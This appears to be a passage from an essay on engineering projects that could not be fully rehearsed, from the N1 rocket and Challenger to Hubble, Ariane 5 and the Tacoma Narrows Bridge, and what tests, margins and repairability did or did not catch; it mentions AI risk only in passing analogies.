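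On the second flight, on 3 July, an engine exploded a quarter of a second before liftoff. The rocket rose about 200 meters, then fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The engine's makers insisted that a loose object had entered an oxygen pump. One of Chertok's colleagues suspected that the pump's rotor had rubbed against its casing, but told only Vasily Mishin, who had succeeded Korolev. If pumps could explode on their own, the flights would have to stop. After Apollo 6, NASA's engineers had kept testing until they could break the igniter line at will. The Soviet team had to choose between explanations without being able to reproduce either, and it modified the pumps and added filters.

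On the third flight, in June 1971, the rocket began to roll. The engines' exhaust and the air moving around its base had produced a larger twisting force than engineers had calculated, and the steering could not overcome it. The fourth flight, in November 1972, lasted 107 seconds and ended a few seconds before the first stage was due to separate. The rocket broke up soon after its six central engines had shut down on schedule. Engineers disagreed about whether the shutdown had burst the propellant lines or a pump had exploded.

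### Why the two rockets fared differently

The Saturn V and the N1 both flew all-up, so all-up testing alone cannot explain why only the Saturn V succeeded. NASA used all-up flights in addition to testing each complete stage on the ground, while the N1's builders used them partly as a substitute for those tests. Chertok thought the faults in the N1's first flight should have been found by firing the whole stage on the ground.

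That seems right for the first flight, because the interference and the broken pipes came from running 30 engines together. A ground firing might also have exposed the exploding pump, particularly if it had used the engines intended for the flight. A full-length firing would have included the shutdown of the central engines. Ground firings would have been much less useful for finding the roll problem, because no air rushes past a stage bolted to a stand. So a test stand could plausibly have caught the faults behind three of the four failures. Nobody knows how many other faults the rocket had, because no N1 ever started its second stage.

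There are several other possible explanations. The Soviet program had less money and started later. Its engines came from a design bureau that had made aircraft engines and was new to rockets. The organizations building the N1 also had to supply the country's nuclear missiles, and rival designers promoted their own rockets. The number of engines made the job harder, but not impossible. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy flew successfully on its first attempt in 2018 with 27 first-stage engines, but SpaceX could fire those engines before flight and had years of experience with the same type on a smaller rocket.

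These explanations are also hard to separate from the lack of ground testing. Korolev gave up the test stand because he was short of money and time. Even with a stand, engineers would have learned less about a particular rocket because they couldn't safely fire its engines twice. Comparing two programs isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

It also depends heavily on one witness, Chertok. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes how the Soviet authorities kept the N1 out of the historical record for more than twenty years, which makes participants' memoirs an important source. Chertok had argued for the test stand and was in charge of the engine monitor that ended the first flight, so he had some reason to emphasize the missing stand. But others drew the same conclusion at the time. After the second failure, Marshal Nikolay Krylov, who commanded the Strategic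 Rocket Forces, wrote to the responsible minister that engineers typically used up 20 to 60 missiles in flight tests before a new design became reliable. That many test flights were impractical for a rocket the size of the N1. Krylov wanted reusable engines and stages that engineers could fire on the ground and then fly without taking them apart. Kuznetsov, the engine designer, produced an engine that could be fired repeatedly, but the government halted the program in 1974, before that engine had flown on an N1.

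### The Space Shuttle's first flight

On 12 April 1981, the Space Shuttle made its first flight into orbit with two astronauts, John Young and Robert Crippen, aboard the orbiter *Columbia*. NASA had flown all its earlier crewed spacecraft without people first.

As with the Saturn V, much testing had come first. Engineers had run the main engines for many hours on test stands and fired the solid-fuel boosters horizontally, one at a time. In 1977 pilots had practiced landings in a test orbiter released from the back of a Boeing 747. But nobody could fire the main engines and both boosters together on a complete Shuttle without launching it, because a solid booster cannot be switched off once lit.

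The first flight revealed a fault in that combination. When the boosters ignited, they sent a pressure wave up toward the orbiter that was much stronger than engineers had expected from tests with a small model. The wave forced a flap at the back of the orbiter beyond its normal range and buckled struts supporting a propellant tank in the nose. *Columbia* also lost 16 heat-resistant tiles, and many more were damaged. It landed safely two days later, and before the second flight engineers changed the launch pad's water system to weaken the wave.

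In 2011, as the program was ending, NASA analysts used thirty years of experience to estimate the risk of losing the vehicle and crew on that first flight. They put it at roughly 1 in 10, compared with about 1 in 90 for the last flights. At those odds, the first crew would still return safely nine times out of ten, so *Columbia*'s safe return was weak evidence that putting people aboard had been a good decision. The analysts also found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, the last of which ended in the loss of *Challenger*. Engineers were fixing the faults they noticed, but most of the risk came from others.

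### TSB's move to a new banking system

Large computer systems present a similar choice, though a failed launch usually causes financial losses rather than deaths. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved the records of about five million customers to a new platform belonging to its Spanish owner, Banco Sabadell. Customers were locked out of their accounts, and some lost money. Over the following year TSB received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2023).

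TSB commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Slaughter and May. Its 2019 report, quoted by Credit Strategy, concluded that the platform "was not ready to support TSB's full customer base" and that Sabis, the Sabadell subsidiary running it, was not ready to operate it. According to Tech Monitor, the inquiry found that 5,359 known faults were outstanding twelve days before the move, 840 of them in the two most serious categories, and that 4,424 remained when the system went live. TSB disputed the inquiry's figures.

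The most serious gap in testing the new platform was that Sabis tested only one of its two data centers. Finextra's *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem* explains that Sabis had recommended this to avoid interrupting cash machines. Slaughter and May found that it had made the problems impossible to identify in advance, Data Center Dynamics reported. Testing one center could show that the other worked only if the two were alike in every respect that mattered, and the obvious way to find out was to test the second. TSB's board agreed that the data centers were a key cause of the disruption.

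The press called the move a "big bang", as in ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration*. The board disagreed, replying, according to IT Europa, that the bank had moved in stages, starting with cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app, and then internal systems. Both descriptions are partly true, because the early stages tested pieces of the platform but the main migration still moved customers' records and most of their daily banking onto it together. The regulators traced the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. A shortage of capacity may not appear until the system is under nearly full load.

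IBM, which TSB brought in to help, described how it had handled a similar move for another institution. Computer Weekly reports that engineers there ran several trial migrations, reversed each one and fixed what had gone wrong. They then opened the new system to the people working on the project, followed by other staff, selected groups of customers, new customers and finally everyone else. This approach requires a way to go back after a failure, which a bank can arrange, unlike the crew of a rocket. It would have let TSB find many of its faults while they affected only a few people, although a capacity problem might have stayed hidden until the last large group joined.

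## Machines that could not be fully rehearsed: space probes, telescopes and nuclear weapons

The Saturn V's builders could fire every stage on the ground, and they could lose an early flight and still continue. People who build space probes and space telescopes often can do neither, because there is usually only one spacecraft and nobody can recreate its operating environment on Earth. They test the parts, calculate how the parts will behave together, leave margins in case the calculations are wrong, and sometimes arrange to make repairs later. The designers of the first nuclear weapons could hold a full trial, but each one used up material that had taken a vast industry years to produce.

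### Curiosity's landing on Mars

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars on 5 August 2012. It weighed nearly 900 kilograms, five times as much as each of the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which had bounced down inside airbags. Prakash, Burkhart and colleagues explain in *Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing System Overview* that earlier methods did not scale up well to such a load. The engineers instead chose a "sky crane", a method nobody had used before to land anything. A rocket-powered platform would lower the rover on cables, set it down at a slow walking pace, cut the cables and fly away to crash.

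Mars has much thinner air and weaker gravity than Earth, so engineers could not test the rover's complete landing here and tested it in pieces instead. *For NASA's Huge Mars Rover, Stakes High for Landing Success* quotes Richard Cook, a manager on the project, as saying that the arrival would be "the first time we've ever done the whole thing end-to-end".

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, tested the parachute in a wind tunnel big enough for a Boeing 737, according to its *Mars Science Laboratory Parachute Qualification Testing*. JPL's *NASA Dryden Hosts Radar Tests for Next Mars Landing* reports that engineers carried the landing radar on a helicopter along descent paths like those they expected on Mars. They also drop-tested the sky crane with a duplicate rover.

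Much of the rest came from earlier missions. The heat shield had the same basic shape as those of the Viking landers of 1976 and their successors. The parachute was an enlarged Viking design, 21.5 meters across instead of about 16, and Prakash and colleagues write that the team chose this size partly to stay close to what had been proven on Viking. Engineers calculated that the heating would exceed what the usual heat-shield material was qualified to withstand, so they switched to one that had already protected a capsule returning to Earth.

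Only a computer simulation covered all seven minutes of the landing. Way's *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* compares the simulation's predictions with the flight. Engineers ran the simulation thousands of times, varying 682 uncertain quantities, such as the state of the atmosphere. The rover landed 2.4 kilometers from its target, closer than about three-quarters of the simulated landings.

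Some of the predictions were less accurate. High in the atmosphere, the capsule slowed so quickly that one phase of the descent ended sooner than in any simulation. The steering program corrected for this within seconds. A more dangerous error occurred at the end of the descent. Because the dangling rover could interfere with the radar, the navigation system stopped using four of its six radar beams and calculated its vertical speed partly from an assumed value for gravity. Gravity at the landing site was slightly weaker than that value, so the rover touched down about 0.1 meters per second slower than the intended 0.75.

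Way points out that an equal error in the other direction could have brought the rover down at or above its limit of 0.85 meters per second, putting a heavy load on the wheels and suspension. The margin was therefore about as large as the error. The team had a more detailed model of Martian gravity but had not used it in the simulation.

Engineers can also choose a design partly because they can check it. The abstract of *Mars Science Laboratory entry, descent and landing system verification and validation program*, written six years before the landing, describes how the limits on testing influenced Curiosity's landing system. The team behind the next rover, Perseverance, which landed by sky crane in 2021, explicitly tried to design the landing system and its test program together (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018, *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation*).

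### The James Webb Space Telescope

Webb was too wide for any rocket, so it had to unfold in space. It launched on 25 December 2021 with a 6.5-meter mirror in three sections and a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court. The telescope cost nearly $10 billion and was headed for an orbit about a million miles away, where no astronaut could reach it. Opening the sunshield took eight days and required 139 release mechanisms, 90 cables and roughly 400 pulleys, among other parts, to work (Knight, *James Webb Space Telescope completes risky sunshield deployment*).

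The whole telescope had 344 single points of failure, meaning items with no backup whose failure would probably have ended the mission. Among them were 178 small electrical devices that each had to release something on command. Kalia, Evans and colleagues, in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, estimated that each device would work with a probability of 0.9994 to 0.9996. If the devices failed independently, the probability that all 178 would work was between

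0.9994^178 ≈ 0.90 and 0.9996^178 ≈ 0.93.

That leaves a 7 to 10 percent chance that at least one would fail. Kalia and colleagues call their assumptions conservative, so the true risk may have been lower.

Engineers tested the telescope and its instruments in a vacuum chamber in Houston, and opened the sunshield several times at a factory in California. They could not open the complete observatory in any vacuum chamber or test it without gravity. The laws of mechanics are the same in orbit, but it is hard to calculate how large, flimsy sheets and slack cables will move when they are weightless. Gravity might hide a fault during a ground test by pulling tight a cable that would be slack in space.

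No test of the sunshield went entirely to plan. A year before launch, NASA asked two of its engineers from outside the project, Leitner and Hyde, to assess the overall risk, including whether to try once more. They concluded that another test would probably make the telescope less safe. Folding and handling wore out the sunshield material, and some of the recent problems had come from the repeated tests themselves. They put the chance that some overlooked interaction would ruin the mission at between 0.1 and 2 percent. (This is a separate risk from a faulty release device.)

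The project relied on inspection and margins in place of a final rehearsal. Its designers had allowed for some stray light, blurring and unwanted warmth. After one of the release devices failed in 2019, the manufacturer redesigned it and ran new tests. At the launch site, specialists checked about 600 points on the observatory, and high-quality photographs provided a record in case questions arose later. Every mechanism worked, but that was the likely result anyway if the risk of failure was 7 to 10 percent.

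### Mars Observer and Viking 1

Mars Observer fell silent in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. It was about to pressurize its propellant tanks, and controllers had programmed it to switch off its transmitter for those few minutes because the small explosive charges that opened the valves might have damaged the transmitter. They never heard from the spacecraft again. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) had to choose among 59 possible failures without any data from the moment of the loss.

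The investigators' leading explanation was that fuel and oxidizer, which ignite on contact, had met in the spacecraft's pipes and burst one. During the eleven-month voyage, a gram or two of oxidizer could have leaked past the valves and condensed in cold pipes. When helium rushed in to pressurize the tanks, it would have swept this oxidizer into pipes containing fuel. They calculated that a few tenths of a gram could threaten the thin titanium tubing. A jet of helium from the burst pipe would then have spun the spacecraft out of control.

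The evidence is circumstantial. Most laboratory attempts to mix the liquids in similar pipes produced no surge in pressure, though one produced a surge to about 300 atmospheres. The investigators also could not rule out a faulty pressure regulator, a short circuit or a part ejected from one of the explosive valves.

If the investigators were right about why Mars Observer was lost, engineers could have found the cause without simulating the whole voyage. After the loss, JPL tested valves of the same types on the ground and measured the leakage within days. Engineers had based Mars Observer on satellites that orbit the Earth, and the investigators thought that managers had relied too much on those satellites' past record. Some systems had changed so much that the record no longer applied, and some unchanged systems needed new tests because they were not designed for a three-year mission to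 another planet.

Engineers could send corrections by radio to Viking 1's lander, an ability that would have been useless to Mars Observer after a burst pipe. The lander had been working on Mars for more than six years when, in November 1982, they sent new software to help preserve its aging battery. According to *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where Yudkowsky uses both missions as warnings about AI, the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to undo the mistake.

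Controllers had no other way to reach the lander, because they had shut down the Viking 1 orbiter in August 1980. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) describes months of commands based on guesses about what had gone wrong. The lander also had a program to start transmitting on its own, and engineers planned to listen for it that May. Neither the commands nor the program restored contact.

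### Hubble's mirror

Engineers could have found the fault in the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror on the ground. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, polished the 2.4-meter mirror using a null corrector, an optical instrument that makes a correctly curved mirror look like a simple sphere. One lens in the instrument was 1.3 millimeters out of place, when its position had to be right to within a hundredth of a millimeter. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces this error to a measuring rod. A patch of coating had broken off the cap on the rod's end, and the technician setting up the instrument had probably mistaken a reflection from the cap for one from the rod itself.

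Opticians then polished the mirror very accurately to the wrong shape. Hubble should have gathered 70 percent of a star's light into a circle with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). When it reached orbit in 1990, that much light was spread over a circle seven times as wide.

Two other instruments had revealed the error before launch. Perkin-Elmer's staff dismissed both readings because they believed the main null corrector was more accurate. Its design was more accurate, but the other two were easily good enough to detect an error this large. The plan did not include an independent check of the mirror's shape.

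A precise optical test of the assembled Hubble telescope would have cost about as much as its optics, because it might have needed two more mirrors at least as large as Hubble's. Managers thought anything less precise would be pointless. NASA's investigators wrote that, in hindsight, a much cruder test could have caught such a large error. Engineers did run a small test on the assembled telescope, but they used it only to check where the light came into focus.

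Hubble could be repaired because NASA had built it for astronauts to service. Investigators were able to work out how badly the mirror was misshapen because Perkin-Elmer had left the faulty null corrector as it was, and they took care not to disturb it. In December 1993, astronauts installed new optics that canceled the error.

### The uranium and plutonium bombs of 1945

The United States used two kinds of atomic bomb in 1945 but tested only one of them first. The other, a uranium bomb, fired one piece of enriched uranium down a gun barrel into another, and together they exceeded the critical mass, the amount needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory had measured how neutrons multiply in uranium and had fired the gun with ordinary uranium. They had also dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a nearly critical assembly, setting off a chain reaction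 for a fraction of a second. But nobody had exploded a complete uranium bomb before 6 August 1945, when one destroyed much of Hiroshima with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

The laboratory had also planned a plutonium gun. Early samples of plutonium, made in a particle accelerator, suggested that it would work. In 1944, physicists tested plutonium from a nuclear reactor and found that it released far more stray neutrons, because it contained more of a second form of the metal. These neutrons would start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect.

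They turned to implosion, which is much faster. Explosives around a ball of plutonium had to go off within about a millionth of a second of each other and squeeze it evenly from all sides. Success depended on how the shock waves converged, which nobody could calculate with much confidence. Two days before the full test, a trial of the explosives without plutonium seemed to show the bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theorists, then worked out that the instruments would have given the same readings even if the implosion had been perfect.

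The full test, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Scientists had bet on the yield, with guesses from zero to 45 kilotons. The official figure is 21 kilotons.

The builders of the uranium bomb did not test it, partly because they trusted their calculations and partly because they had only enough enriched uranium for one bomb, which a test would have used up. A week after the Trinity test, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, advised that the chance of the uranium bomb performing poorly was small enough to ignore. He put that chance at about 12 percent for the plutonium bomb, even though that design had just worked.

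Trinity also raised a danger that could not be rehearsed, which made it a first critical try. In 1942, Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the atmosphere. Using theory alone, the physicists correctly calculated that hot air would always lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, even on assumptions that favored ignition.

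### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, scientists from the same laboratory made a serious mistake about a different reaction. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, they detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. About 40 percent was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. The tritium then takes part in the fusion that powers the bomb. The designers assumed that the remaining 60 percent, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But lithium-7 also produces tritium when a fast enough neutron hits it, and it releases another neutron. The extra tritium increased the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

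An earlier successful test had not revealed this. America's first full-scale hydrogen device produced about 10 megatons in 1952, but its fuel was liquid deuterium and contained no lithium.

Bravo killed someone even though it was a test in a remote place. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Other tests in the series also had yields far from those predicted. Later in March, a device with an even higher share of lithium-7 produced 11 megatons instead of the 4 first predicted. In April, another device produced about a tenth of a megaton instead of the expected one megaton.

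### Theory, margins and repair

These cases suggest that a calculation can replace a trial when designers have identified the few quantities that determine the result and have measured each of them. The designers of the uranium bomb had nearly done this. General progress in a science is not enough. Nuclear physics was far more advanced in 1954 than in 1945, but Bravo's designers misjudged what lithium-7 would do. Mars Observer's chemistry was familiar and its valves were available to test, but apparently nobody had asked how much the valves would leak in eleven months.

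Margins can make up for errors in quantities that engineers have thought about, as happened several times during Curiosity's descent. They are less useful against an effect nobody has included, because nobody knows how large the margin should be. They also need to cover errors in both directions, including those that may look like a success to the designers. At Bikini, the danger zone was too small because the bomb was more powerful than planned.

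Engineers can make up for faults that theory and testing both missed if the fault leaves the means of repair intact. Hubble's mirror was flawed, but the Shuttle could still reach the telescope and its other systems still worked. But on Viking 1, a faulty update disabled the channel that engineers needed to fix it.

Webb fits this pattern badly. Engineers could not fully validate their models of how it would unfold, its last sunshield tests had revealed problems, and nobody could have gone to repair it, yet it worked. Careful inspection may explain this, but one success is not enough to tell. Hubble also fits badly, for a different reason. The theory was sound, a rough test was affordable, and two instruments had already detected the fault, so its failure has more to do with how people handled evidence than with the limits of rehearsal. Even the uranium bomb is weaker support than it appears,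 since its designers had no spare bomb to test and its success at Hiroshima was a single trial.

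## When success with earlier versions misled engineers

Unlike the designers of the uranium bomb, who had no earlier bomb to learn from, other engineers have had a long run of successes and trusted it too far. A new machine may operate outside the range in which the old one worked. An effect that was negligible at a small scale may dominate at a larger one. People may also count near misses as successes, or test every part of a mission and miss a fault in how the parts work together.

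### Ariane 5 and a faster trajectory

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The rocket carried two identical guidance units, which measured its motion and orientation. Before launch, each unit ran a routine to align its sensors. The routine made sense only while the rocket stood still, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had arranged this more than ten years earlier, so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds they could restart it without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The Board presumed that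 engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The failure then took five steps.

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so one of the alignment routine's results, which depended on that speed, grew far larger than it ever had before.
2. The software tried to convert this result from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number didn't fit, which caused an error.
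3. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any error. The active unit was running the same software and shut down less than a tenth of a second later.
4. As it failed, the active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer took for flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

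The alignment routine would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

Engineers had anticipated this kind of error and identified seven variables that might not fit their formats. They protected four but left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin. For the variable that failed, this was true on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked that variable against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

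The shutdown rule also rested on the assumption that any failure would be a random hardware fault. In that case a second unit would probably still be working, so switching off the faulty one was sensible. But the two units ran the same software and shared all its design faults, so the backup gave no protection.

An ordinary ground test would have exposed the problem. The supplier could have put a guidance unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerations from Ariane 5's planned flight. The project did run many simulations of the complete flight with much of the real equipment connected, but it used software models in place of the two guidance units. Engineers had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and partly because the simulator couldn't generate precise enough signals for them. The Board considered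 these arguments technically valid but thought a less precise test of the whole system would have been better than leaving the units out. When investigators later ran the software with the actual trajectory, it failed the same way.

A misleading record from an earlier system is probably easiest to catch when the cause is a changed operating range, because engineers don't have to discover anything new. They need to write down the conditions under which the old evidence holds and compare them with the new operating conditions. The specification for Ariane's guidance unit did not list these limits.

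### Bridges in which a minor effect became dominant

In *The 30-year failure cycle*, Brady describes a 1977 study in which the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents. These included the failures of several famous bridges whose designers had followed the accepted practice of their time. In early bridges of each type, some factor had little effect on strength or stability. As engineers built longer and more slender versions, that factor became decisive, but their design methods still left it out. Sibly and Walker called this "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

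A design that works at one size can fail at a larger one because different properties of a structure grow at different rates. If builders double every dimension of a stone beam, it weighs eight times as much, but its cross-section is only four times as large. The stress from its own weight therefore doubles. Writing for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), the engineer and historian Henry Petroski notes that Galileo opened a book on mechanics with examples of large ships and obelisks that broke after builders had scaled them up from smaller ones that had worked.

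In the 1840s, British railway engineers built bridges from cast-iron beams joined end to end and reinforced with wrought-iron ties. The longest, with spans of almost 100 feet, crossed the River Dee. In American Scientist (2004), Petroski quotes a historian's account of the government inspector who passed it in 1846. The inspector disliked the design, but "virtually admitted" approving it because so many similar bridges appeared to be successful. The bridge collapsed in 1847. Engineers had thought of the ties as a reserve of strength, but the ties were also compressing and bending the beams.

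The best-known case is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the early nineteenth century. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and stiffened his decks with trusses and diagonal cables. This worked so well that by the 1900s designers hardly considered the danger, and over the following decades they gradually left the stiffening out.

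The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940 with a main span of more than half a mile. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for New York's George Washington Bridge, which had opened nine years earlier. The span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the George Washington's ratio. Weight and width had helped keep earlier decks still, whether or not their designers relied on them for that.

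That November, the deck twisted back and forth in a 42-mile-per-hour wind until it broke. The wind was too weak to push the bridge over, but the twisting deck changed the airflow around it in a way that made the twisting grow. An investigation concluded that the design had met the accepted practice of the day.

Engineers had seen warnings in other bridges. The Golden Gate Bridge had rippled slightly in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge, between New York State and Ontario, had swung enough to endanger it. Engineers added cables to several bridges but couldn't agree where to attach them, because they didn't understand the motion. Checking the design against a list of known limits would have saved Ariane 5 but not the Tacoma bridge, because nobody had listed the relevant limit. Roebling's study of old failures gave engineers a reason to run a wind-tunnel test. Testing a model that could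 bend and twist like the real deck might have helped, since such a test can reveal a motion that nobody has a theory for.

Two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and London's Millennium Bridge in 2000, later failed in a similar way, but less seriously. Their designers had allowed for the vertical force of footsteps but ignored the small sideways push of each step. When the bridges swayed slightly, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the sway worse. A test in Paris with 150 people dancing to a beat had not revealed the problem, but the opening crowds did, and both bridges closed within days. Engineers fitted the Millennium Bridge with dampers and reopened it in 2002.

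### The claimed 30-year cycle

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the major bridge failures came about 30 years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in Scotland in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and several steel box-girder bridges around 1970. They suggested that knowledge of a design's limits might be lost from one generation of engineers to the next, but they offered the interval as a point for discussion, not a serious finding.

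In 1993 Petroski extended the cycle by naming the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from its towers on straight cables, as the type most likely to fail around 2000. None did. He then argued that the two swaying footbridges might count instead, although neither fell, and suggested that a cable-stayed bridge might fail around 2030. After a highway bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse Kind of* suggested that the predicted failure had come seven years late. Brady reports that Petroski excluded that collapse because its cause was undersized connecting plates and not a new type of behaviour. The cycle is almost impossible to disprove if it can include bridges that stayed up and leave out one that fell.

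The cases are also a tiny selection. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses a database of American bridge failures in which the worst year by far was 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded, and the timing of floods is unrelated to generations of bridge design.

The mechanism may be real even if the interval is a coincidence. But Sibly and Walker started from accidents, so their cases cannot show how often engineers extend a design without trouble. Engineers have so far succeeded in extending cable-stayed bridges. They originally meant these bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, and by 2006 they were designing some with spans of more than 3,000. Many of the bridges vibrated in the wind, and engineers controlled the vibration with dampers and ties. Petroski still thought in 2004 that the theory had a dangerous gap.

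### Challenger and damage that became acceptable

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint between two segments of a solid-fuel booster. Two rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint.

The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had based the Shuttle's booster on the Titan III's, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found important differences between their joints. Tightly fitting insulation helped keep the gas away from the Titan's O-ring, while the Shuttle had only putty between the gas and its O-rings, which had to hold the full pressure.

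A ground test revealed the weakness in 1977, before the Shuttle had flown. Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but when they filled a casing with water at high pressure, the joint opened. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center called the design unacceptable and recommended changing it. Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same.

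Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings at all. Once flights began, managers repeatedly found reasons to accept the damage.

| Flight | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into an O-ring | The top-level review before the next flight heard nothing about it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches; an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, so flights continued |
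| January 1985 | Soot had blown past the first O-ring, and heat had reached a second | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | An O-ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | NASA's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The April damage was almost twice the calculated maximum. Managers explained that the calculation assumed the ring would seal, and they blamed a leak check that had missed a bad seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between segments. The leak check also blew holes in the putty, through which jets of gas could reach the O-rings. In the first nine flights, engineers found damage in only one joint between segments. After NASA raised the pressure of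 the check, they found such damage on more than half of the flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalization of deviance. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* finds the same pattern in AI releases.

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, objected to how NASA had reasoned from past flights. Officials had noted that the erosion went only a third as deep as the cut needed to make an O-ring fail, and had called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not crack at all.

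Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The flight record was very weak evidence for management's estimate over the engineers'. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, all 24 Shuttle flights had returned safely. That record alone rules out only failure probabilities above about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if management was.

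The near misses and the records of other rockets were much more informative. About 1 in 24 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900), and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate for mature designs. Even the Shuttle engineers were probably too optimistic, since NASA's analysts later estimated the risk on the early flights at roughly 1 in 10.

*Challenger*'s last launch was also in unusually cold weather. The night before, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred anywhere from 53 to 75°F. They had left out the flights without damage. With those included, the joints between segments had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with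 damage would have been about 1 in 300.

Laboratory tests in 1985 also suggested that O-rings sealed less well in the cold. Thiokol's engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart as the joint would move. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Three early test firings on the ground, at 40 to 49°F, were more reassuring because they caused no damage, but they took place before NASA changed the putty and the leak check.

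The joint was at 31°F when *Challenger* lifted off, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so here too the operating conditions had changed. Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers first supported them, then reversed the advice. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the recent history of O-ring damage.

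Tests had already found the fault before the accident, so better tests alone would not have prevented it. Engineers needed a rule, set before the first flight, that any unexpected damage counted as a failure until someone had explained it and corrected the cause. NASA had come closer to such a rule after Apollo 6, when its engineers kept testing the igniter line until they could reproduce the break.

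### Starliner and the gaps between tests

Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew to orbit in December 2019, without a crew. After separating from its Atlas V rocket, it was supposed to fire its engines to enter a stable orbit and then fly to the International Space Station. But the clocks on the capsule and the rocket were out of sync, Gizmodo reports, so Starliner's computers miscalculated how far along the mission was.

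The engines did not fire on time. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) explains that a separate communications fault then delayed the controllers who were trying to take over. By the time they had moved the capsule into a stable orbit, it had too little fuel to reach the station. While Starliner was in orbit, engineers corrected a second coding error that could have caused the capsule to collide with its service module after the two separated for the return. NASA listed this error among the flight's main problems. The capsule landed safely in New Mexico two days after launch.

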